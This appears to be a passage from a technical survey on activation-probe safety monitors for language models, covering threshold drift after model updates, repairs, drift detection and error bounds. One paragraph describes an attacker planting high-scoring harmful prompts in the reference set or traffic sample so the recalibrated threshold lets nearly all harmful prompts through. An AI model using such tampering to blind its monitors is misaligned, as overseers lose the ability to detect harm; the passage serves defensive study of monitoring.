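In most of these failures, the representation appears to have moved. In a sample of 42 combinations, probes refitted on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still in the model.

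Shire and Kim measured the false-alarm rate with the threshold left unchanged, which Duan didn't do. In their study, one update raised false alarms from 1% to 15% with almost no change in AUROC. Across their 18 main comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Duan's criteria for a stale probe use only AUROC and would have flagged none of the 18.

In the ten comparisons where false alarms rose, detection rose too, as in the "up by 1" row of the first table. The exception was the update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, which resembled the "down by 1" row. Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

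Ten in 18 is a poor estimate of how often this happens, because eight of the ten came from the first nine comparisons. Those were mostly updates from a base model to its chat version, with prompts in raw text. Shire and Kim chose the other nine comparisons by a rule fixed in advance. These were mostly updates between chat models, and only three crossed either limit.

The changes were usually more than an equal shift in all scores. Shire and Kim modelled them using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the harmless scores, before (0) and after (1) the update. Each old score x becomes

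x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀.

In the opening example, if the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold of 2.33 is (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and false alarms rise from 1% to 6.4%. This method, which allows both the mean and the standard deviation to change, came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90% of 63 test cases, compared with 73% when only the mean could shift. This method explains the change after the fact, because it uses the harmless scores from the updated model.

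Safety training may cause larger shifts than other fine-tuning. After 25 steps of training Mistral-7B on a safety dataset, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general instruction data. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. They trained only one model this way, with a single run for each combination of dataset and amount of training.

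### Repairs without new labels

The simplest repair, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, corrected the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested it. This doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the comparison with the largest rise in false alarms, detection was 35% after the repair, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts must also resemble current harmless traffic, so short prompts would not give the right threshold for million-token inputs.

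Duan's repair, *realignment*, changes the activations instead. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the frozen probe. This repaired all 111 combinations that needed it, counting any that recovered at least half of the lost AUROC. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the map, and the false-alarm rate was still more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases with one and in 13 of 27 with the other. An operator who realigns the activations therefore still needs to check the probe's threshold.

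Two other repairs can use unlabelled traffic, which an operator always has. *Quantile transfer* keeps the share of flagged traffic constant:

1. Before the update, score a sample of traffic and record the share above the threshold.
2. After the update, score a new sample with the same probe.
3. Set the new threshold so that the same share lies above it.

Quantile transfer assumes that the proportion of harmful prompts hasn't changed. In the opening example, if 1% of traffic is harmful, the probe flags about 1.7% of all prompts. If the harmful share later rises to 5%, quantile transfer raises the threshold to about 3.4 to keep flagging only 1.7%, and detection falls from 75% to 34%. Shire and Kim found the same effect. With a stable 1% of harmful traffic, the false-alarm rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5%, detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

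*Restandardisation* corrects the probe's inputs. Many probes first rescale each entry of the activation vector as

z = (h − m)/s,

where m and s are that entry's mean and standard deviation on the training prompts. The repair has three steps:

1. Run a set of reference prompts through the updated model.
2. Compute a new m and s for each entry.
3. Keep the probe's weights and threshold, and use the new m and s.

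The reference prompts must contain the same proportion of harmful prompts as the original training data, usually half. Suppose harmless prompts average 2 on some entry and harmful ones 4, so m = 3, and an update adds 5 to both. On a balanced set the new m is 8, and harmless prompts lie 1 below it, as before. On traffic that is 1% harmful, m is 7.02, and harmless prompts lie 0.02 below it. Relative to m, every prompt is now 0.98 higher than it would be with the balanced set, which in the opening example would raise false alarms to about 9%, even before any change in s.

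Shire and Kim measured false-alarm rates of 1.0 to 1.7 times the target when they used the probe's balanced training prompts as the reference. When they used traffic that was 1% harmful, the rates were 5 to 24 times the target, which was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine comparisons. Unlabelled traffic is therefore a poor reference for a probe trained on balanced data, even if the traffic hasn't changed.

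An attacker can also raise the threshold by adding harmful prompts to the reference set. If a threshold may flag ten of 1,000 stored prompts, and someone adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, only those ten are flagged and the threshold ends up above every harmless prompt. With this kind of tampering, detection fell below 2% in all nine comparisons. Quantile transfer failed as badly when 2% of the traffic sample was planted. That attack is easier because anyone who can use the service can send prompts, without needing access to a stored set.

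## Detecting drift with few or no labels

An operator who updates a model knows when to check its probes, but traffic changes without notice. To catch those changes, the operator needs a test that raises an alarm. The test can err by raising an alarm for a shift that leaves the readout as accurate as before, or by missing a shift that makes the readout stop tracking its concept.

### Changes in scores, inputs and activations

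The simplest test compares today's histogram of scores with an old one. It catches a shift that moves all the scores up or down, but it misses the style probe's failure, which left the histogram unchanged.

Measures of confidence don't detect it either. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 both have an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the concept's average entropy doesn't change. Estimating accuracy from the probe's average confidence gives 95% on both datasets, although actual accuracy falls from 98% to 40%. The entropy gate in MixCEM, the bottleneck design by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, depends on the same signal.

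Activations contain more information than the score. Suppose one entry of the activation vector records style and another records truth, each as +1 or −1. Half of the statements are polished and half are true in both the old and new datasets, so a test that checks each entry separately finds no change. Testing both entries together does reveal a change, because polished but false statements go from 1% to 30% of the dataset. However, a linear classifier trained to tell old statements from new ones would do no better than chance, since both datasets are symmetric around zero.

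If only the labels change, as when a developer redefines cyber misuse, no test on unlabelled data can detect the change, because the activations stay the same.

### False alarms in daily monitoring

A test that often raises alarms when nothing has changed will soon be ignored. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted the false alarms of five common detectors on an income dataset with 14 columns. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with batches drawn from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm over five repetitions:

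| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The population stability index (PSI) sorts a column's values into ten bins and sums (q − p) ln(q/p) over them, where p and q are a bin's old and new shares. Sampling noise alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n for n records. With 50 records, that average is 0.18, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, so at least one of 14 columns will usually exceed the threshold even without drift. With 200 records, the average falls to 0.045.

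A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss real shifts. Singh also shifted the age column by up to 20 years. The KS test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all columns at once, almost never did.

Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms. The study's detailed results don't support this, because the counts are identical with and without the correction. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would give a false alarm on about half of all days, so the supposedly uncorrected KS test probably already included a correction. The problem is larger for activations, where testing 2,304 entries separately at the 5% level would give about 115 false alarms per batch.

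Repeating a test every day also adds false alarms, about 18 a year at the 5% level. A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence over time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, built one for chatbots with a limited job, such as handling returns. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear readout to the model's activations that separates in-scope requests from a sample of out-of-scope ones.
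2. Set its threshold using only in-scope requests, so that it rejects about 5% of them, for example.
3. Start a running total E at 1. Multiply it by p/0.05 after each rejection and by (1 − p)/0.95 after each acceptance, where p is a higher rejection rate chosen in advance.

With p = 0.30, each rejection multiplies E by 6 and each other request multiplies it by 0.74. If the readout still rejects 5% of requests, the average factor is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74 = 1, so E does not grow on average. On unchanged traffic, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the operator watches. If the readout rejects 30% of requests, E typically reaches 20 after about nine requests.

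### Harmless and harmful shifts

A sequential test controls false alarms when nothing has changed, but traffic can also change harmlessly. Li and colleagues tested this with banking requests covering 77 intents, such as reporting a lost card. They put 38 intents in scope and 39 out of scope. They also had a language model paraphrase 500 in-scope requests without changing the intent, so a good gate should accept the paraphrases.

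| Score | Out-of-scope requests rejected | In-scope paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | 4% | 13% |
| Mahalanobis distance from in-scope requests | 18% | 100% |
| Distance from their main directions of variation | 12% | 89% |
| Distance from the nearest in-scope requests | 9% | 73% |

All four scores rejected more of the harmless paraphrases than of the requests they should have rejected. The distance-based scores measure how unusual an activation is, and new wording apparently changes activations more than a new intent from the same bank does. For comparison, each score rejected 5% or 6% of unchanged traffic in a separate test on film reviews.

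Larger shifts were easier to detect. When travel requests were in scope, the linear readout rejected 94% of banking requests. Its failure on fine distinctions may depend on the set-up, because its AUROC was 0.45 in the test above but 0.958 in a separate comparison on the same 77-intent collection.

### From a shift to its effect on accuracy

Even a correct alarm doesn't show how much accuracy has fallen. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a database fault records zeros for active users, who are no more likely to cancel than before.

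They compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new data. Optimal transport pairs each new example with an old one and keeps the old label. The average errors in the estimated F1 score were:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
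| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the cause it assumes, and when both causes were present, assuming no change gave the best estimate. Probes have a similar ambiguity. Activations can change because users write differently or because a developer updated the model, and an operator can separate these two causes by running the same prompts through the old and new models.

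Another way to predict errors is to check whether a model is still computing its answers in the usual way. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) first locate the part of the activations that holds a key intermediate result. For a question about whether an item costs between two given prices, this result could be whether the item costs more than the lower price. They copy that part from a new input into runs on inputs that the model answered correctly. If the outputs change as they should under the usual mechanism, they expect the model's answer to the new input to be correct.

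On familiar price questions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.955 for an ordinary probe. When the currency format changed, the method's AUROC fell to 0.856 and the probe's fell to 0.627. The method was the best on eight of ten shifted tests. It needs no labels from the new data, but it needs a known mechanism and several extra runs per input. It also predicts the model's errors, which may differ from a concept readout's errors.

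### Disagreement between two readouts

An operator with two readouts for the same concept can count how often they differ. Suppose a second probe reads truth without error. It disagrees with the style probe whenever style and truth differ, which happens for 2% of statements in training and 60% in deployment. The operator would see this increase within a few dozen statements without labelling any of them, even though the style probe's histogram does not change.

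Even if the second probe is right only 90% of the time on both datasets, disagreement rises from about 12% to 58%, as long as its errors are independent of the style probe's.

The probes' verdicts have to be compared statement by statement, because both probes classify half of the statements in each dataset as true, so their totals would match. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) shows a milder version of this problem, caused by running a model with different batch sizes and numerical precision. Changes in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because new errors and new correct verdicts cancelled out. The study therefore recommends measuring agreement on individual examples.

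If the operator knew that the second probe tracked truth, they could use it instead of the first. Disagreement is more useful when the second readout is too slow to run on all traffic, like a large language model applied to a sample of the text, or when nobody knows which readout is better. In the latter case, a rise in disagreement doesn't show which readout has failed, and the alarm may be unnecessary if it was only the backup.

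The method fails if both readouts use the same proxy. If two probes both read style, they agree on every statement in training and deployment, yet both are wrong on 60% of the deployment statements. This is a real risk for readouts fitted to the same labels. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's swap test has the same limitation. The second readout should therefore be trained on different data, preferably with examples where the suspected proxy and the concept disagree.

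Disagreement can also help an operator choose which cases to label first. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) tested monitors that predict how a hint in the prompt affects a model's answer. All of them did worse on questions where paraphrasing changed the effect of the hint, and one monitor's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower there. The operator can find such questions by running the model on both wordings.

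### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

For continuous scores, correlation plays the same role as the rate of agreement. Ying and colleagues used a form of it to explain why some truth probes transfer between datasets and others don't. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, they define the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* as

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

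This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe A's score is s_A = w_A·h + b_A. The constant b_A doesn't affect the variance or covariance, so the variance of s_A is w_AᵀΣw_A and the covariance of s_A and s_B is w_AᵀΣw_B. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the formula above.

The ordinary cosine ignores Σ and can be badly misleading. For example, the probes w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they look like opposites. But if the first input coordinate has a variance of 10,000, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first coordinate. The correlation between the scores is then (10,000 − 100)/(10,000 + 100) = 0.98.

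Ying and colleagues compared both measures with the AUROC of probes trained on one dataset and tested on another. The Mahalanobis version explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 entries but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so much of the ordinary cosine reflected probe weights that hardly affected the scores. In simulations with five kinds of data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis version and at most 0.553 for the ordinary one.

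The style example helps explain the close fit. The style probe's verdicts correlate with the truth at 0.96 in training and −0.20 in deployment. Its AUROC is 0.98 in training and 0.40 in deployment, exactly (1 + correlation)/2 in both cases. In Ying and colleagues' comparison, the second probe was trained on labels from the test dataset and ranked that dataset almost perfectly, so its score was nearly a substitute for the label.

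Fitting the second probe requires labels from the target data, and anyone who has those can measure the first probe's AUROC directly. An operator can therefore use the similarity between the probes to explain a failure to transfer, but not to predict one from unlabelled data. The correlation between two existing probes can be computed without labels, but this is another form of the disagreement test and fails in the same way when both probes rely on the same proxy.

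### Audits and calibration monitors

A few labels are enough to expose a failure as large as the style probe's. Suppose someone labels ten random statements and raises an alarm if the probe got at least three wrong. An alarm would go off in about one audit in 1,000 at the training error rate of 2%, and in 99% of audits at the deployment error rate of 60%.

Random audits work poorly for rare concepts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, 300 random prompts contain an average of 0.3 harmful ones, too few to estimate the detection rate. Auditing only flagged prompts gives a good estimate of how many flags are correct but can't reveal misses. Labelling extra prompts just below the threshold helps if the missed prompts score there, but a probe that has failed may give them very low scores.

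Labels can also show whether a readout is still *calibrated*, meaning that its scores match how often the concept is present. For example, about 80% of inputs scored 0.8 should have the concept. Of the statements that the style probe scores near 0.95, 98% are true in training but only 40% in deployment. A calibration monitor checks for such changes as labels arrive.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents a monitor for models that predict a number as a probability distribution. The monitor records where each true outcome falls within the predicted distribution and tests whether the pattern of these positions changes. Like SCOPE, it multiplies evidence into a running product. If the pattern is stable, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

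Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input space. Seven standard detectors at their default settings had false-alarm rates from 0.9% to 99.6%. The best of them, ADWIN, was also faster than Farran's monitor, with delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations for the same three types of change, but it has no comparable guarantee for longer streams.

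Farran's monitor also raises alarms when calibration improves, and it can miss a change that follows a long stable period. In the experiment, the monitor received the true outcome after every prediction, but most operators of concept readouts have far fewer labels.

### Regime-conditional verification

Operators can reduce the number of labels they need by monitoring without labels and collecting them for an audit only after an alarm. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) do this for safety classifiers, which classify each exchange between a user and a chatbot as safe or unsafe. They fit two linear probes to the classifier's internal state, one for exchanges classified as safe and one for those classified as unsafe. Each probe estimates the probability that the classification agrees with the operator's written policy. GPT-5-Nano applied that policy to produce the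 training labels, and its labels matched human labels on 92% to 93% of exchanges.

The two verdicts need separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Agreement with the policy was higher with two probes than with one in all 60 paired comparisons.

The system reverses a verdict if the verdict's estimated probability of being correct is below 0.5. These reversals improved agreement with the policy for all three classifiers on both datasets. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, agreement rose from 86.4% to 92.6%. Across the six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the classifiers had passed.

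To detect drift, Sandoval and Topcu count how many estimates fall below 0.5 and below 0.95, separately for each verdict, and raise an alarm if a count stays above its normal level. They tested this on Llama Guard 3 with 2,000 ordinary exchanges, followed by 19,000 in which a new category, such as fraud, grew steadily from 0% to 30% of traffic. There were ten categories, with ten runs each. They compared their monitor with a KS test on the classifier's own score and with ATC, a method that counts low-confidence verdicts:

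| Monitor | Runs detected | Median share of new category at alarm | False alarms on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probes | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on the classifier's score | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| ATC | – | – | 90 of 90 |

About 420 exchanges from the new category had arrived by the time it reached 11.5% of traffic. The KS test was only slightly slower and had no false alarms, so the correctness probes added little to detection. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because the 90 ordinary runs are variations of a single stream.

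The test also favours all monitors of this kind, because the failures came with new subject matter. It doesn't show how the monitors would perform if the topics stayed the same and only the correct labels changed. The average of the probes' estimates equals the classifier's true rate of agreement with the policy only if the probes are still calibrated on the new traffic, and drift can also make the probes miscalibrated.

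In a separate experiment, each alarm led to an audit. Sandoval and Topcu refitted the probes on up to four batches of 300 labels and used another 300 to check the result. The refitted system passed if its detection and false-alarm rates were each at most five percentage points worse than before the drift. It passed in 79 of 100 cases, and the median number of labels used across all 100 was 600. In 35 of the 79 cases, the old probes had detected at least as much harm on the same check, so some of these repairs may have been unnecessary.

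They also introduced several new categories one after another, adding each to the reference traffic after a successful repair. Two of the five sequences ended when a new category triggered no alarm. Audits followed only from alarms, so there were no labels to show whether an alarm was needed.

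## What can be bounded, and from which assumptions

An alarm shows that traffic has changed, but not how wrong the readout may now be. A bound is a number that the readout's error rate will not exceed. Every useful bound needs either labels from the new data or an assumption about that data.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose an operator has labelled old data, unlabelled new data and a frozen readout r, and wants an upper bound on r's error rate on the new data. Without further assumptions, the only valid bound is 100%:

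1. In world A, the correct label of every new input is the one r gives, so r's error rate is 0%.
2. In world B, the correct label of every new input is the opposite one, so r's error rate is 100%.
3. The old data, the new inputs and r are the same in both worlds, so any method computes the same bound in both.
4. A bound that holds in world B has to be 100%, so the method also gives 100% in world A.

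World B is far-fetched, but excluding it requires an assumption. A natural one is covariate shift, where each input keeps its correct label. This determines the labels of new inputs that also occur in the old data, but long texts almost never recur word for word. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift isn't enough, even if the old and new inputs have similar distributions or if some classifier under consideration does well on both datasets. The paper also constructs pairs of problems that can't be told apart without new labels, where importance weighting of the old examples greatly helps in one and does serious damage in the other.

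Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but it can still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of these examples can be unlabelled.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put the missing knowledge into a term of its own. Let S be the old (source) data and T the new (target) data, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be a readout's error rates on them. Let H be a class of readouts, such as all linear probes at one layer. Then for every h in H,

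ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

- ε_S(h) is the error on the old data, which the old labels reveal.
- d is the divergence between the two datasets. Half of it is the largest change, from S to T, in how often any two readouts in H disagree. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate it.
- λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) for any single readout h′ in H. It is small only if one readout does well on both datasets.

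To prove the bound, let h\* be the readout that achieves λ. On a new input, h can be wrong only if h\* is wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their disagreement rate on T. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on S. On S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

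In the style example, let H contain two readouts, one for style and one for truth. They disagree on 2% of old statements and 60% of new ones, so ½d = 0.58. The truth readout is always right, so λ = 0. The bound for the style probe is 0.02 + 0.58 + 0 = 0.60, which equals its error rate on new statements.

An operator can measure the 0.02 and the 0.58, but not the 0. Here are three possibilities with the same old data and the same new inputs:

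| Correct labels on the new data match | λ | Bound | Style probe's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth readout | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The style readout | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0 |
| The opposite of the style readout | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows are worlds A and B. Only λ separates the three cases, and computing it takes labels from the new data.

Suppose the model's state records style but not truth, so H contains only the style readout. The divergence is 0, because there is no second readout to disagree with, and λ is 0.02 + 0.60 = 0.62. Everything the operator can measure looks good, but the probe is wrong on 60% of the new data. Builders could cause this problem by removing whatever distinguishes new activations from old ones. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives such a counterexample, in which a representation with low error on the old data still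 fails on the new data.

For real probes, the bound is usually too loose to use, even if λ is 0. When the divergence comes from m unlabelled examples of each dataset, Ben-David and colleagues add a margin for sampling error,

4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m],

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and v measures the flexibility of H. For linear probes on vectors of 2,304 numbers, v is 2,305. With a million examples from each dataset and δ = 0.05, the margin alone is about 1.03, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

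The divergence can also be close to its maximum. If a linear classifier can tell old inputs from new ones perfectly, it agrees with a readout that always answers "old" on every old input and disagrees with it on every new one, so ½d = 1. Collections of prompts can be nearly this easy to tell apart, as the 96.6% accuracy in *When Benchmarks Lie* shows.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the old-data error from the bound for readouts that meet an extra condition. For every f in H, the rate at which the readout disagrees with f on the old data must not exceed f's error rate there by more than a small tolerance. The style probe narrowly fails this condition because it disagrees with the truth readout on 2% of old statements, and the truth readout is never wrong. Even if the probe met the condition, its bound would fall by only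 two percentage points and would still include λ.

### Searching for a critic

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) replaces λ with an assumption that is easier to judge. It trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the deployed one on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The bound on new error is the old error, plus the increase in the two classifiers' disagreement from old to new data, plus a margin for sampling. It holds if the correct labels don't produce a larger increase than the critic does. The critics are linear functions of a network's internal features, so the assumption is roughly that the correct labels follow a simple rule.

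In the style example, the best critic is the truth readout, and the bound is again 0.02 + 0.58 = 0.60. With 10,000 examples from each dataset and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.03, much smaller than before. But if the activations record only style, no critic can increase the disagreement, and the bound is about 0.05 while the true error is 0.60. The assumption is then false, and we can't detect this from unlabelled data.

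Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on image classifiers, where the bound almost always held, even when accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. A linear critic has the same form as a linear probe, so one could run the method on a language model's activations, but the bound might be too loose to be useful. In Jayabahu's ally and rival game, a readout of the truth and a readout of the prescribed answer agree on every ally trial and disagree on every rival trial. Each is a perfect critic of the other, so the error bound on rival trials would be about 100% for both, even though one of them is always right.

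### Learners that may refuse

Another approach gives a guarantee only on some datasets. In *testable learning with distribution shift*, an algorithm receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data. It either outputs a classifier with a guarantee for the new data or rejects the new data. It must accept, with high probability, when the old and new inputs have the same distribution, which rules out an algorithm that always rejects.

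In the usual version, the guarantee is that the new error is at most

opt + λ + ε,

where opt is the lowest old error in the class and ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. If both truth and style are readable, opt and λ are 0, so an algorithm that accepts has an error of at most ε. If only style is readable, the old and new inputs look the same and the algorithm has to accept. Its guarantee is then 0.02 + 0.62 + ε, and the operator has no way to know that the middle number is 0.62.

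The computation is also demanding. For linear classifiers on D-dimensional inputs from a normal distribution, Stavropoulos cites an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as D to the power 1/ε². With 2,304 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is about 10³³⁶ steps if we ignore constants in the exponent. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that without any assumption about the training inputs, an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even if one linear classifier labels both datasets perfectly. Rejecting individual inputs is no easier than rejecting the whole dataset, because an algorithm for either task can be converted into one for the other. The obstacle disappears if the algorithm can first obtain labels for training inputs it chooses.

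Some neural networks are more tractable. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further condition on their spread. The guarantee is a bound on squared error, and it also contains λ.

These theorems all cover classifiers or networks that the algorithm itself trains. None of them gives a guarantee for an existing probe on a language model, although linear classifiers have the same form as linear probes.

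### What a labelled sample buys

Labels from the new data make it much easier to bound the readout's error rate. Suppose someone labels 300 random cases from current traffic and the frozen readout gets all of them right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With three errors in the 300 cases, the limit is about 2.6%.

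This calculation works for any readout, including a concept readout in a language model, and it doesn't matter what the readout has learned. It does have conditions:

- **The cases must be random.** Auditing only flagged cases isn't enough.
- **The readout and threshold must be fixed in advance.** If the operator tries ten thresholds on the same 300 cases and keeps one that made no errors, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.75%.
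- **Misses and false alarms need separate samples.** To limit the miss rate to 1%, the operator needs 300 cases where the concept is present. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, finding them at random means labelling about 300,000 prompts.
- **The limit applies only to the traffic sampled.** If a new kind of request later makes up 10% of traffic and the readout gets all of it wrong, the error rate could be almost 11%.

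Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use the same principle to certify image classifiers. They label each image by a vote among the labelled images with the most similar activations in a frozen vision network. One test uses ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They use 80% of the photographs as labelled neighbours and the rest to measure the error. DINOv2-L had a measured error of 37.5%, and the certificate guarantees an error of at most 43.0% with 95% confidence. On the original ImageNet, the figures were 20.9% and 23.1%.

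Göring and colleagues attribute the wider gap on ImageNet-V2, 5.5 points against 2.2 on ImageNet, to the harder setting. The smaller sample explains it better, since only 2,000 images were left to measure the error, compared with about 10,000 for ImageNet. With 10,000 images, their formula would give a gap of about 2.6 points at the same error rate. Both the neighbours and the evaluation images had ImageNet-V2 labels, so the certificate is a held-out test of an image classifier on the new data. It doesn't bound how well labels transfer from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, and it is simpler than bounding a concept readout fitted elsewhere.

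One step in their proofs could save operators some labelling. A classifier's error rate is at most a second classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Suppose an audit has shown that a slow language-model monitor is wrong on at most 2% of current traffic, and a probe disagrees with the monitor on at most 3% of the same traffic. The probe's error rate is then at most 5%. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so one audit can cover several probes.

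### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* doesn't bound a readout's error rate. It replaces each single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The standard method has three steps:

1. For each of n labelled calibration examples, compute a score that is high when the model finds the correct label unlikely. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives that label.
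2. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. When a truth probe gives "true" a probability of 0.9, the set contains only "true". When the probe gives it 0.6, the set contains both "true" and "false".

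The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate, but a poor model returns larger sets.

A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. When we calibrate the style probe on its original data, the correct label has a score of 0.05 for 98% of statements, so the threshold is 0.05 and every prediction set contains one label. On the new data, each set still contains one label, but only 40% contain the correct one.

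Changing how a model runs can have a similar effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets and changed only their numerical precision and the randomness of their sampling. Tests run under the same settings as calibration substantially overstated reliability under other settings.

### Conformal methods for shifted inputs

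In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a weighted version that counts each calibration example in proportion to how much more common such inputs are in the new data. It keeps the 90% guarantee if the weights are correct and each input's label probabilities stay the same.

In the style example, statements whose style and truth disagree rise from 20 to 600 per 1,000, so each gets a weight of 30. The others fall from 980 to 400 and get a weight of about 0.41. The threshold rises to 0.95, and every set contains both "true" and "false". These sets satisfy the guarantee but give the operator no information, which is reasonable for a probe this bad. Calculating these weights requires activations that reveal truth as well as style. If they reveal only style, the old and new data look alike, every weight is 1, and coverage stays at 40%. The method's assumption then fails because the chance that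 a polished statement is true has changed.

With high-dimensional inputs such as prompts, weights are hard to estimate, and a few examples can receive most of the total weight. A 2023 version of conformal prediction by Barber and colleagues uses weights chosen in advance and doesn't need exchangeability, but coverage may fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how far the data have shifted. Measuring that amount requires labels from the new data.

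Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate weights from sentence embeddings and limit the influence of extreme ones. They tested 16 language models on multiple-choice exam questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With standard conformal prediction, every model fell well below 90% coverage on some pairs, and several models missed 90% on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised the median coverage for every model and made the shortfalls smaller and rarer, but its prediction sets were somewhat larger. Its theorem guarantees only 90% coverage minus an unknown gap.

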